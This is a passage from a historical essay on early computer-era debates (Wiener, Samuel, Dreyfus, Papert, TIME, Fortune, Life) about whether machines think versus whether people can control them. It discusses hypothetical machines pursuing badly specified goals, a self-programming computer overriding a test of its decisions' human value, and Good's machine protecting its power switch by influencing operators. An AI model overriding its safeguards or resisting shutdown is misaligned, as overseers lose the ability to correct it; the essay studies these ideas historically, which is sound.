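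The industry could cite reassuring figures from a 1961 Bureau of Labor Statistics study of twenty companies where installing a large computer had affected 2,800 employees. The companies had laid off only nine of them. Yood thinks this is a little misleading, because some companies moved staff to other departments and relied on marriage and pregnancy to reduce the number of women they employed.

The campaign was about unemployment, and nothing in Yood's account suggests that the industry was responding to warnings about machines with the wrong aims. If people worried about computers mainly because of their jobs, jobs may have competed with control for public attention at least as much as the question of whether machines could think did. But by 1960, the people who knew most about computers had been telling the public for over a decade that these machines only followed instructions.

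### Wiener's article in *Science*

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it had made people complacent about the dangers of machines. *Science* published the article on 6 May 1960. Wiener had adapted it from a lecture he gave in December 1959 at the Chicago meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

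He began with an attitude that he attributed to "the man in the street" and wanted to reject entirely. He wrote that people assume machines cannot be original, often saying that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put into it. They conclude that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who can interfere with it or change its policy at any time. As a result, he wrote, many people had "pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques" and rejected Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

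Here Wiener, a contemporary, was stating a version of the displacement claim. The belief that machines lack originality is Lovelace's objection, which people used to deny that machines can think. According to Wiener, people also used it to conclude that humans could control machines. In his account, the public had heard of the danger and thought they had a good reason to dismiss it, rather than having been distracted from it.

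Wiener's statement is limited evidence about the public. He named nobody who had reasoned this way and cited no survey or article. He had also spent ten years giving warnings that he felt people had not taken seriously enough. But he described specifically how the dismissal worked, so it is possible to look for examples.

Wiener argued that machines that learn to play draughts show originality and escape from the "completely effective control" of their makers. Such a machine stops from time to time to examine the record of earlier games. It works out which weighting of factors, such as the number of pieces and their mobility, would have corresponded best to winning, and then plays on with the new weights. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

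A programmer who loses to a machine at draughts has lost only a little control. The programmer can no longer predict the machine's moves but can still turn it off, and the machine can weigh only the factors that the programmer listed. By arguing that machines are original, Wiener accepted that originality was the issue, though his best argument did not depend on it.

In that argument, he was willing to suppose that people could eventually understand everything a machine does. But machines work so quickly that people might not understand what one was doing until long after it had finished, when even correct criticism could be too late to matter. In the same way, a driver may see a wall and know how to brake but still hit it because he reacts too slowly.

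He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles may work well, but he cannot stand because he gets no feedback from them about his position. An operator may likewise have a working switch and not know when to use it. Turing had spoken in 1951 of turning off the power "at strategic moments", but people might not recognize those moments until they had passed.

Wiener's most alarming example in the 1960 article, which he used again in *God and Golem, Inc.*, was a machine that would learn when to launch nuclear weapons by playing a war game. A machine can learn draughts by playing many games, but it could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. The techniques of war would also change before anyone had gathered enough experience. Programmers would therefore have to write their own rules for victory,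 and the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" that destroyed the country.

A machine learning draughts trains on the rules of the real game, but for war the programmers must write substitute rules, which they cannot compare with a real war until it is too late to correct them.

The bottle factory is a much simpler and more useful example. An owner programs a factory for maximum productivity, and he may go bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell, made "before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier". The machine only has to keep following his instructions while he lacks the information that would make him stop it, so it does not have to be original, able to learn, or even very fast.

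Wiener's general lesson was that people who cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it". He thought scientists were in a similar position. Science develops over such long periods that an individual scientist can see only a small part of where his work is leading, so he has no right to assume that moving faster is always better.

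Elsewhere in the article, Wiener argued less carefully. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He argued that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters, and that machines might come to dominate people in the same way as they improved. But a slave's intelligence is a problem for his master because the slave has interests of his own, and Wiener did not explain where a machine would get such interests. He also wrote of the "real tactical intentions" of a machine's operations. Readers who wanted to deny that machines have intentions could therefore do so and feel that they had answered the whole article.

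Wiener kept to his diagnosis in later interviews. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, he said there was definitely that danger if people were not realistic, and that it was essentially "intellectual laziness". He said some people had been so "bamboozled" by the word "machine" that they did not realize what machines could and could not do.

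### Samuel's reply

On 16 September 1960, *Science* printed a reply to Wiener by Arthur Samuel of IBM, a leading expert on learning machines who had written the best-known draughts program of the kind Wiener described. In the central passage, which Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints in abridged form, Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in".

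That last remark is almost exactly the saying Wiener had given as an example of the public's mistake. Samuel was aware of this, and in the version that Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes, he added "Wiener to the contrary".

His reply can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine has no will.
2. Unless it malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in.
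3. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, specified in advance, or are subsidiary intentions that it derives from these by following the programmer's rules.
4. It cannot do anything until someone has instructed it how to proceed.
5. Therefore, people need not fear that machines will take over.

Samuel wrote that to believe a machine has a will is to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. His conclusion reached newspaper readers. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 page with the headline "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". *Fortune* also described Samuel's work in *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964). John Searle made a version of the no-will argument decades later.

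Even if all four premises are true, the machine running the bottle factory could still bankrupt its owner. It has no will, and so no desire for bottles or hostility toward him. He has given it the objective of maximum productivity and instructed it how to proceed. It orders more sand and keeps the furnaces burning all night because its rules allow it to work out that these steps increase output. In Samuel's terms, these are subsidiary intentions derived from the programmer's, so everything the machine does follows from what the owner put in.

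At most, the premises therefore rule out a rebellion, but not other serious harm. Samuel's third premise treats what a person intends and what a person specifies as the same thing, though Wiener had tried to separate them. The owner intended to make money but specified that the factory should make bottles. The second premise has a similar weakness, because people who put in an instruction also put in all its consequences, including those they have not thought of. Turing had made this point against Lovelace ten years earlier. None of the premises concerns time, which was central to Wiener's case.

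A defender of Samuel could reasonably object that the owner has lost money but still controls the factory, since he can turn it off any day he likes. To show a takeover, Wiener needed to explain why a machine would prevent people from interfering with it, and his comparison with slaves did not explain this. Omohundro's argument about the chess robot later did, without assuming that the machine had a will. So Wiener had not shown how machines would take control of mankind, but Samuel was wrong to think that their lack of a will made it impossible.

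Samuel's best available answer was that the bottle factory is a case of human error, which people can correct with better instructions. The owner should have told the machine to stop when the unsold stock reached a certain size. Wiener had once taken much the same view, writing in 1952 that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will but "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

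This answer has a lot of merit. It places responsibility on the people who write the instructions, so a company cannot blame its computer. It also describes how programmers deal with most faults, including one that Wiener discussed. Draughts programs played the end of a game clumsily because they used the same strategy throughout, although the main problem changes once few pieces are left. Wiener explained that a programmer could add a separate search for the best policy at that stage, and this fix would not require anyone to worry about the machine's will.

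But the programmer could find this fault only because the machine had already played badly, which did no harm in a game of draughts. The bottle manufacturer also finds his mistake, but he may be ruined first. With a machine that controls nuclear weapons, people would have to get the instructions right the first time. Calling the mistake a human error assigns blame, but it doesn't help people find the mistake in time or show that the machine is safe.

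The exchange is the clearest example from these years of what the displacement claim describes. Wiener raised the question of control, and Samuel dismissed it largely by arguing that a machine has no will. One exchange cannot show how common such dismissals were, and it is hard to tell how much Samuel's depended on this argument. He worked for a company that wanted customers to feel comfortable with its computers, and he might have found another reason to reject the warning. His reply also did not simply silence Wiener, since newspapers reported it as an answer to him.

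Samuel (1981) returned to the dispute two decades later in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a commentary on Wiener's 1952 paper of the same title. He called the 1952 paper "level-headed" on the whole, contrasted it with the *Science* article, and wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers had done a great deal of good.

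This is a different argument from the one he made in 1960. It relies on experience, and it is quite persuasive as a judgement of the computers people had used up to 1981. It is weaker as a reply to Wiener's war game, because Wiener was warning about what would happen if people gave a learning machine control of nuclear weapons, and twenty years of useful office computers had not tested that.

Samuel's explanation of Wiener's calm in 1952 also weakens Samuel's argument. He wrote that Wiener had been complacent partly because he believed computers would always be severely limited. Wiener had thought they could not store and process information, which had become their main use. By 1981 engineers were promising chips with a million circuit elements per square centimetre. If Wiener had been calm because he underestimated computers, he had good reason to become less calm when he saw what they could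 do.

### Armer, Dreyfus and Papert

People who believed machines could be intelligent disagreed with the builders' denials, but they too argued mainly about what machines could do. Armer wrote his 1960 paper to improve the climate for research on machine intelligence, and in it he discussed the idea that a computer is an "obedient slave". Using this phrase to deny that a computer is intelligent repeats Lovelace's objection, but "obedient" also implies, reassuringly, that the computer will stay under control. People can argue about whether the slave is intelligent without asking what happens if it obeys a bad order. By Wiener's reasoning about slaves, anyone who persuaded the public that computers were becoming intelligent also gave people a reason to doubt that computers would stay obedient.

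The best-known dispute of the 1960s began when RAND issued *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965). Dreyfus complained that other philosophers were out of touch with the actual research. Some asked when people would be justified in saying that a robot that behaved just like a human was thinking. Others insisted that no machine could love or make moral choices. Both groups wrote as if highly intelligent machines already existed. He thought the only reasonable question was how far people could program a digital computer to do simple things that children and some animals can do, such as playing games and recognizing patterns.

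In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers could not get much further toward intelligence than they already had. He described a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960 the chess program Simon had written with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation, with disappointing results.

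Dreyfus argued that these failures had a common source. People rely on a background awareness of things they are not attending to, distinguish what is essential from what is accidental, and tolerate ambiguity. He did not believe anyone could program a digital computer to do the same, and thought that further progress in some areas would need an entirely different kind of machine, more like the brain.

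None of the paper's headings is about controlling machines. Dreyfus mentioned Wiener, but as an example of someone who had believed exaggerated reports about chess programs. Readers who accepted his argument had a reason not to worry about very capable machines, since they expected nobody to build one soon. This is a better reason than a machine's lack of a will, because how much harm a machine can do depends partly on its abilities. But it holds only while machines remain weak, and it does not cover a simple machine put in charge of something important.

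The mathematician Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote an angry rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of getting nearly all his facts wrong and of treating the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. Papert took particular pleasure in reporting that Dreyfus had since lost badly to a chess program by Richard Greenblatt.

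Much of the memo is about why computers in the mid-1960s played draughts better than chess. Dreyfus had classed draughts as a game that a machine can calculate and chess as one that it cannot. Papert replied that no computer can calculate either game to the end, so the difference is one of degree. A typical position offers about 7 legal moves in draughts and 30 in chess, so looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means considering about 118,000 sequences (7⁶) in draughts and 729 million (30⁶) in chess. That makes chess much harder, but a faster computer or a better way of choosing which moves to examine can reduce the difficulty.

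Papert refused to discuss whether computers have experiences. He warned readers that discussions of whether a mechanical secretary was feasible easily and often turned into discussions of whether it would have an "inner experience" like ours, a change he had noticed "sometimes with great amazement". His remark is useful because he had no interest in proving that the question of thinking displaced the question of control. It suggests that one question about machines could easily replace another, though the change he described was from ability to experience, not from control to thinking.

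In his preface, Papert came closer to Wiener's concerns. He sympathized with people who feared that technology threatened society's structure and values, and wrote that "the steady encroachment of the computer must be faced". He called it cowardice to respond by hiring philosophers to assure them that computers could not encroach any further on the activities they considered uniquely human. Like Wiener, he thought people were using a belief about what machines cannot do to avoid a problem that machines were creating. He was also defending his own field against a critic, which gave him a motive to describe the critic's admirers as afraid of the facts.

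Papert then explained that he would have liked to write a different essay, about the problems people have in "integrating man and machine into a coherent system of thought", but felt a more direct duty to answer Dreyfus. By his own account, the argument about what computers can do had taken time he wanted to spend on something else. Few readers would have known this in 1968, because the memo was a draft marked "not for distribution". The essay he had in mind seems to have been about how people should understand themselves in relation to machines, not about what the machines would aim at or who could stop them.

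## Newspapers and magazines, 1946 to 1975

Within a day of ENIAC's unveiling, American newspapers were calling it a brain, a robot and a "mechanical Einstein", and they continued to after its builders objected. Two content analyses describe writing about computers in this period, but neither measured how often writers discussed machines' goals or who could stop them. Individual articles show that the question of control reached ordinary readers, usually in stories about whether machines could think.

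### The ENIAC headlines

At ENIAC's press demonstration in February 1946, the mathematician Arthur Burks told reporters that he was going to add 5,000 numbers together, and pressed a button. The machine finished in one second, before they had looked up. He then had it calculate, in 20 seconds, the path of a shell that would take 30 seconds to reach its target.

Martin studied the headlines that followed, using 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947. She found them among court papers from a lawsuit between Sperry Rand and Honeywell. The papers included personal files of Mauchly and of another computer pioneer, John Atanasoff. The clippings may be less representative of the coverage than Martin assumed, because inventors and lawyers had kept them for their own purposes. An inventor is more likely to save a story about a "wonder brain" than a dull one.

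In most cases Martin analysed only the headline, since many readers look at little else. She sorted the nouns by what they compared the machine to (brain, robot, human, calculator or computer) and the adjectives by the qualities they gave it (fast, intelligent, infallible or conscious). She also looked at verbs, for the actions they attributed to the machine, but reported no categories for these. She printed 36 headlines as examples, in five groups:

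| How the headline described ENIAC | Headlines printed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| As a brain | 8 | "Magic Brain Spurs Science and Technology" |
| As a robot | 5 | "Robot to Yield Weather Data" |
| As fast and intelligent | 7 | "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein" |
| As a person in some other way | 5 | "Mechanical Quiz Kid" |
| As a calculator or computer | 11 | "5000 Problems A Second Easy for Calculator" |

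Martin did not report how many of the 48 articles belonged in each category, so these numbers reflect only the examples she chose. Still, the largest group uses fairly plain nouns and includes the headlines from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Daily Globe*. Ten of the 36 headlines contain the word "brain" but only two contain the verb "think", and much of the excitement was about speed.

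None of the 36 headlines is about the machine's aims or whether people could stop it. The *Los Alamos Times* called ENIAC "a mathematical Frankenstein" but praised its speed and freedom from mistakes. The item in Martin's material that comes nearest to Wiener's later concern is a March 1946 cartoon from the *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin*. It shows people handing a political decision to a machine, with government officials standing in front of ENIAC and waiting for the right ratio of prices to wages. Headline writers had little reason to raise such concerns, since ENIAC only did the arithmetic that people had set up for it.

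Martin argued that such headlines shaped public attitudes for decades. She inferred this from later surveys, the earliest from 1963, in which people agreed with statements that resembled the headlines. That agreement could also have arisen because reporters borrowed ideas that their readers already had from science fiction. Martin herself cited research by Joseph Klapper, who thought that the press contributes to people's attitudes but is not their main cause.

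### *Scientific American* and *New Scientist*

In Martin's account, journalists exaggerated and computer scientists tried to correct them. Natale and Ballatore (2017), in *Imagining the thinking machine*, objected that scientists had done much of the exaggerating. To show this, they chose two magazines in which researchers wrote for readers outside their fields. They took 1,240 articles from the index of *Scientific American* and found about 600 more by going through every issue of *New Scientist* from its launch in 1956 to 1975. They then closely read about 100 articles from each magazine.

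Researchers found three recurring patterns in newspapers and magazines. One was describing machines with words that usually apply to people and animals. The mathematician John Kemeny wrote in *Scientific American* in 1955 that for every human activity "we can conceive of a mechanical counterpart". In 1971 *New Scientist* ran the headline "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling" over a report about a robot that gathered information by touch.

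Writers also forecast what machines might do in the future. In 1960 *New Scientist* suggested that machine intelligence might help find a cure for cancer, because cancer could be defined as an error in a feedback system. In 1964 one contributor to the magazine had no doubt that within twenty years a single computer would control traffic in the busier parts of cities.

The remaining pattern was controversy. The physicist Louis Ridenour calculated in 1951 that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it and the power of Niagara to run it. Natale and Ballatore found that critics were already active in the 1950s and 1960s, which histories of AI often describe as a time of high hopes before the disappointment of the 1970s. They argued that the critics helped to keep the idea of a thinking machine alive, because a dispute attracts attention and takes up space.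 They compared this to parapsychology, the study of supposed phenomena such as telepathy, where believers and sceptics depend on each other to keep the subject going.

If this is right, the scientists who told the public that computers could not think may have prolonged the debate they hoped to end. Each article carrying their denials added to the coverage of whether machines can think and left editors less room for other subjects, so the thinking question could have crowded out the control question in this way. But Natale and Ballatore did not test whether coverage grew after a dispute, or whether ideas that nobody disputed faded sooner. They also selected articles because they bore on thinking machines, so the subject would naturally seem lively in their sample. And a dispute about control should have prolonged attention to control in the same way, and newspapers did report one between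 Wiener and Samuel in 1960.

Neither study had a category for machine aims or control. Natale and Ballatore quoted a 1952 *Scientific American* article whose author expected research on games to lead to machines that "will make decisions in business and military operations". They used it as an example of a forecast and did not discuss whether its author had considered what such machines would try to achieve. They gave only one sentence to worries about the consequences of automation, with jobs as the example.

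Neither study can show that the thinking question dominated coverage of computers, because neither sampled that coverage as a whole. Natale and Ballatore considered *Popular Mechanics* but left it out because they found too little in it on their subject, though it had run a 1946 story on ENIAC under the headline "It Thinks With Electrons". According to TIME's *The Computer in Society* (2013), a retrospective on the magazine's own coverage, TIME ran only two cover stories on computers up to 1965. The second reported that computers were doing more than 700 kinds of task, from bookkeeping to monitoring underground nuclear explosions. A reader could have learned a good deal about computers from pages of such coverage without encountering either question.

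### Two magazine features of 1950

The earlier of those two cover stories, TIME's *The Thinking Machine* (1950), appeared on 23 January. According to History of Information's *Artzybasheff Anthropomorphizes the Harvard Mark III*, the cover showed Harvard's Mark III computer as a naval officer, above the caption "Can Man Build a Superman?" The article returned more than once to the possibility of machines out of control, but each time the writer soon changed the subject.

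TIME began with Wiener, who warned of a second industrial revolution that would devalue the human brain. He predicted automatic factories that would order their own materials and pay the bills. Some of his colleagues accused him of sensationalism. In the next section, "What Is Thinking?", "machine-radicals" argued with conservatives who held that computers "do only what they are told". The leading conservative, Howard Aiken of Harvard, believed that computers had the rudiments of every part of human thinking except imagination, which he could not define.

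TIME reported, under the heading "Psychotic Robots", that some "philosophical worriers" expected very intelligent computers to develop wills and desires, like the robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* The article then described Wiener's comparison of computer faults with mental illness, followed by an IBM engineer's account of a machine that hated to wake up in the morning.

In the final section, "Ruler or Tool?", the writer asked whether a time would come "when the machines rule—perhaps without seeming to rule". Twenty years later, Good told a similar story, in which people who trust a machine's advice gradually lose the power to switch it off. The writer's answer came from young engineers in Aiken's laboratory. They said that when a machine behaves badly, they treat it as a responsible person and blame it for its stupidity, but when it does well, they call it a tool that clever humans built.

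The joke changes the question from who rules to whether the machine counts as a person. Both this change and the move from Wiener's factories to "What Is Thinking?" fit the displacement claim. But the magazine's account of Wiener's warning was mostly about the value of human labour, so readers had heard little about machines with the wrong aims before the subject changed. The writer may also have ended on a joke simply because it made a good ending.

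The Saturday Evening Post published *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950) less than a month later. Its photo captions described Aiken as infuriated by the suggestion that computers can think, and Wiener as seeing a startling similarity between computers and brains. Aiken believed that computers "can't think any more than a stone".

Near the end of the article, the reporter described Wiener's fears as a "Frankenstein's-monster threat", but the threat came from other people. Greedy individuals or totalitarian governments could use computers to rig markets and restrict personal liberty, and ordinary workers would have nothing left to sell. The reporter wrote that the men who built the machines did "not share these terrors". They testified that computers would create hundreds of thousands of jobs, and they expected a happier and healthier civilization. This answered the worry about work, but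 nobody in the article replied to the worry about dictators.

The same article illustrates the control question better with an anecdote. Soon after Harvard's first large computer began work, the Army sent a problem that seemed to make no sense, about getting an immense output of energy from a tiny amount of matter. The staff solved it and realized only after Hiroshima that they had been doing the mathematics of the atomic bomb. They had understood every step the machine took without knowing what the work was for. The dispute between Aiken and Wiener about whether the machine was thinking would not have helped them find out.

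### Wiener in the newspapers

On 22 September 1948, the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* ran a story about the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch under the headline "Warns Machines May Some Day Take Over The World", which raised machine control without mentioning thinking. Afflictor's *Old Print Article* reproduces the story.

However, a headline or opening line about machines taking over can mislead. On 18 August 1950, three days before *The Human Use of Human Beings* went on sale, the same newspaper opened a story about Wiener with "If Russia doesn't ruin us the robots will". The rest of the story, which Afflictor reprints, is about employment. Robot factories would take over routine work within 10 or 20 years, or within five if there were a war with Russia, and if the nation misused them, the depression of the 1930s would look like a "pleasant joke". Nothing in the story concerns a machine that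 does harm while following its instructions. A researcher who coded only the opening line would probably file the story under control rather than jobs, so Martin's method of working mainly from headlines would be risky for this purpose.

Wiener had tried to explain the control question in a newspaper. In 1949, according to Pessimists Archive, the editor of the *New York Times* asked him for an article on what "the ultimate machine age" would be like. The editor rejected his first draft and asked for another. In the second, Wiener used old stories about genies in bottles to explain that a machine will do what people ask, even when they should have asked for something else. The editor then wanted the first draft back to combine the best of both, but Wiener declined because it would take too much coordination. The *Times* therefore missed the chance to publish a clear statement of the problem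 a year before Turing published his paper on the imitation game. Nothing in the account suggests that debate about machine minds contributed to this.

Newspapers covered Wiener's December 1959 lecture in Chicago. Freethink shows a clipping from an unnamed newspaper with the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil", and reports that coverage of his warnings presented him as a new and better-educated Samuel Butler. The headline misrepresents his views. His best arguments in the lecture, about speed and about badly stated purposes, do not require a machine that thinks. He also did not regard the machines as evil, and in his bottle factory example the owner goes bankrupt because the machine does what he told it to.

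The headline also made Wiener's warning easy to dismiss, because a reader who was sure that machines cannot think could reject "machines that think" without learning what he had argued. When newspapers reported IBM's reply in 1960, one ran a headline assuring readers that "electronic brains" offered no threat of taking over the world. Both sides of a dispute about control therefore reached the public in the language of the debate over whether machines can think. Wiener was partly responsible for this, because he had opened the lecture by attacking the belief that machines cannot be original, which a sub-editor could easily have mistaken for his main point.

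### *Fortune* asks whether the computer will outwit man

In the October 1964 issue of *Fortune*, Burck named three fears about computers. One was mass unemployment. Another was that computers would become so intelligent and creative that most people would sink to a humiliating and inferior place in the world. The third was that the machine's "neat, clean decisions" would tempt people to stop making the important decisions themselves, including moral and social ones.

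Burck had dealt with unemployment earlier in the same series. He proposed to use research on artificial intelligence to judge two fears together, that people would prove inferior to computers and that they would surrender decisions to them. He reasoned that if computers ever surpassed human brainpower "broadly defined", their judgements would be superior too, and there would be no point in worrying about handing decisions over to them.

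This reasoning settles much of the control question near the start of the article. A machine may be better than any person at finding ways to reach a result, but the result may still be one that nobody wants. Burck may have meant "broadly defined" to include wisdom about what to aim for. If so, the research he went on to describe was a poor test, because nearly all of it was about skill.

Most of the article is about how human a computer can become. Burck discussed draughts and chess, a program that chose shares much as a trust officer would, and the *Illiac Suite*, a piece of computer music that tended to exasperate people who heard it repeatedly. He printed a grammatical but meaningless poem by a computer, "Lament for a Mongrel". He estimated that the instructions for writing like Shakespeare would be several times as long as Shakespeare's works, and that writing them might require more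 talent than Shakespeare had.

Burck raised the question of control when he discussed copying the brain. He repeated Samuel's view that machines have no will, but Samuel admitted that somebody might one day build a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. Samuel thought this about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. Burck supported him by estimating that the parts would cost more than a billion billion dollars, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. That estimate is far too high, because Burck had put the brain at 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which comes to about 10.5 billion dollars, less than half of what the United States spent on landing people on the moon. Even with 10,000 connections per cell, the parts would cost only about a trillion dollars.

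Samuel added that people could improve such a machine only by understanding thinking better, and that their ability to control it would grow with that understanding. Turing had already given a reason to doubt this when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. Burck had an example available in the Perceptron, a machine by the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt that learned to recognize letters by strengthening its own connections. A 1961 *Life* article, quoted in Rough Type's *The machines are taking over*, had reported that even Rosenblatt could no longer predict how the Perceptron would react to a new problem.

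Burck returned to the fear that people would surrender decisions to computers only at the end of the ninth of his ten sections. He led into it with the psychologist Ulric Neisser's explanation of why computers do not think like people. Neisser said that human thought develops as a person grows, is tied to feelings, and serves many motives at once, even when people believe they are concentrating on one thing. A computer works only on the problem that somebody has set it, which one researcher told Burck was its great merit.

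Neisser saw danger in the difference between machine and human thinking. He said that if machines really thought as men do, there would be "no more reason to fear them than to fear men". Because they don't, people can rely on them only in situations that the programmer anticipated. This limit does little harm in technical work, where success is fairly simple to define. In social, military or moral decisions, what people want is as subtle as human thinking, and they expect the decision-maker to do the right thing when something unexpected happens.

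Neisser agreed with Samuel that a computer has no mind like ours, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Samuel thought the machine was safe because it had no will, while Neisser thought that a machine with few motives would ignore everything its instructions left out. His remark about fearing men is less reassuring than it sounds, since people have good reason to fear some men, and a machine that thought like a man but much faster would be a new problem. But his main argument does not depend on anyone building such a machine. The argument also shows that interest in how machines think could lead a writer to the question of how to control them.

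Burck then summarized an article from *Science* by David Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler. In their example, a computer plots the route of a new highway from physical measurements, and the result may look complete although nobody has asked whether the road will be ugly. They worried that a machine's decisiveness would lead people to skip value judgements and feel no longer responsible. They also worried that military systems would react too fast for the people nominally in charge to decide anything. They wanted people to hold back from using machines to make decisions about human affairs "until we can determine more perfectly what we want from the machines". These concerns about control, which Burck presented to business readers, do not depend on what a machine is like inside.

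Burck accepted that the warnings made a valid point but thought they were one-sided and based on supposition. He argued that the warnings themselves were evidence that people were unlikely to overlook the problem, and that experts were already studying the speed of military systems. He also thought that programming forced people to state their problems so carefully that they could hardly miss the shortcomings of their programs. Most computers, he added, belonged to businesses, and a company that left its judgement to a machine would be vulnerable to smarter competitors.

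The point about competition is the best of these, because competition limits mistakes even when nobody foresees them. But it does so by letting companies fail, and no comparable limit exists for a machine that advises on nuclear war. Competition could even make things worse if a company or an army that waits for people to check the machine loses to one that doesn't. Burck's claim that a warning is evidence that people will heed it is much weaker. Wiener had been warning people since the 1940s, and Burck's own article contained little sign that anyone had acted on his warnings.

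The article spends many pages on whether computers can be creative and a few paragraphs on who should check their decisions. That balance fits the displacement claim, but Burck's reasons for dismissing Johnson and Kobler's warnings do not. His argument was about managers and markets, not machines' lack of will, and he could have made it even if nobody had ever asked whether machines think.

### The interview with Wiener

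In February 1964, eight months before Burck's article, U.S. News & World Report opened an interview with Wiener by asking whether computers might someday get the upper hand over men. Of the more than thirty questions that followed, only one was directly about whether computers think. Wiener replied briefly that they can learn to improve their performance by examining it, and that whether to call this thinking was "a terminological matter".

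The magazine still used the language of thinking to present the interview. It ran the headline "Machines Smarter Than Men?" and asked in the introduction about the danger of "thinking machines" getting out of hand. Wiener kept returning to what people do. He said that if men prove less intelligent than the machine, "that will be suicide" and not assassination. Asked whether talk of thinking robots taking over the earth was science fiction, he said it was, unless people got the idea of leaving everything to "Tin Mike", his nickname for the machine.

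When the interviewer asked about military decisions, Wiener repeated his warning about a machine that learns from war games and wins according to a badly chosen definition of victory. He said people had been asking for machines that would tell them when to push the button, but he wanted machines that would tell them when not to push it and what would happen if they did, in many different circumstances.

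Just before the interview, the magazine's readers had seen a simpler account from Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous in the hands of an irresponsible person but which nobody would think of banning. The comparison accounts for misuse by criminals and dictators, but not for Wiener's general, who is responsible and careful but has written down the wrong definition of victory. It also leaves out that a computer, unlike a knife, can keep running after the person using it stops.

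Wiener could deal with the thinking question in two sentences because he was the one answering. Burck had to interest business readers in a long article, so he built it around the contest between man and machine. The two articles appeared within a year of each other, and both explained that a machine can pursue a badly chosen goal. The American press had therefore presented this idea to its readers by the end of 1964, though it is unclear how many noticed it.

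Some articles drew on Wiener for milder warnings. *The Cybernated Generation*, TIME's second computer cover story, published in April 1965, ended by describing a machine that had confused its key words and was "qualitatively inferior to any schoolboy". It then quoted Wiener's last book on the mistake of expecting "our new mechanical slaves" to let us rest from thinking. A reader could agree with this warning about laziness without supposing that the machine might do anything worse than give a silly answer.

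### Did talk of thinking help the warnings into print?

The debate about whether machines can think may have drawn public attention to AI goals and control rather than displacing it. Newspapers might have ignored Wiener's lecture if editors could not have described its subject as thinking machines. A headline about badly specified criteria would have sold few magazines, but Johnson and Kobler's sober argument about highways and responsibility reached the readers of *Fortune* inside an article about whether the computer would outwit man.

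The best evidence for this view is *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The robot could find a ramp, push it against a platform and roll up to knock off a block. The subtitle called it "a machine with a mind of its own". Darrach wrote that the robot's computer showed that machines can think. He quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Other researchers told Darrach to allow fifteen years.

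Darrach asked what guarantee there was that machines making vital decisions would always consider people's best interests. Minsky answered that there was none unless people provided it. Programmers could have a computer test each important decision for its value to human beings, but a computer that wrote its own programs might write one that overrode the test. Darrach added that there need be "no question of computer malice" in this, so readers of an article about a machine with a mind learned that the danger did not depend on the machine wishing anyone harm.

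Darrach also asked why people could not unplug the machine. Minsky replied that switching off a system that runs a country's economy or defense would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and that the Russians, who were three years behind, would then have America at their mercy. Minsky was describing a machine that people leave on because they have come to need it, whereas the machine in Good's argument about the power switch, published the same year, protects itself by influencing its operators. Darrach wrote that Minsky and Papert believed people would have to solve the problem of control before putting computers in charge of systems essential to society's survival.

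Darrach was not a careful reporter (he called Turing "Ronald"), so his quotations may not be exact. That hardly matters for establishing what the public could read. *Life* was a popular picture magazine, and the passage covers the control question more fully than anything in *Fortune*.

*Life*'s 1961 article "The Machines Are Taking Over" used the same approach but offered much less. Its subtitle said that computers might soon outthink man. In the article, the machines were mostly taking over work, including that of middle managers and writers of pop songs. One expert said that humans would remain supreme "if they take care", but the passages that Rough Type quotes do not explain what taking care would involve. They end with a joke about a computer that claims to be God when its programmer asks whether there is one.

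Talk of thinking machines probably helped some warnings get into print, though the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* had found "take over the world" dramatic enough by itself in 1948. But such warnings depended on a claim that many readers would not believe. Anyone who found the idea of Shaky's mind absurd, or who remembered Minsky's forecast after 1978 had passed without it coming true, had a reason to dismiss the rest of Darrach's article. That would have been a mistake, because Darrach also pointed out that the telephone network, the airlines and the distribution of food would break down at once if somebody disconnected their computers, which were already running in 1970.

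## News coverage from the 1980s to 2009

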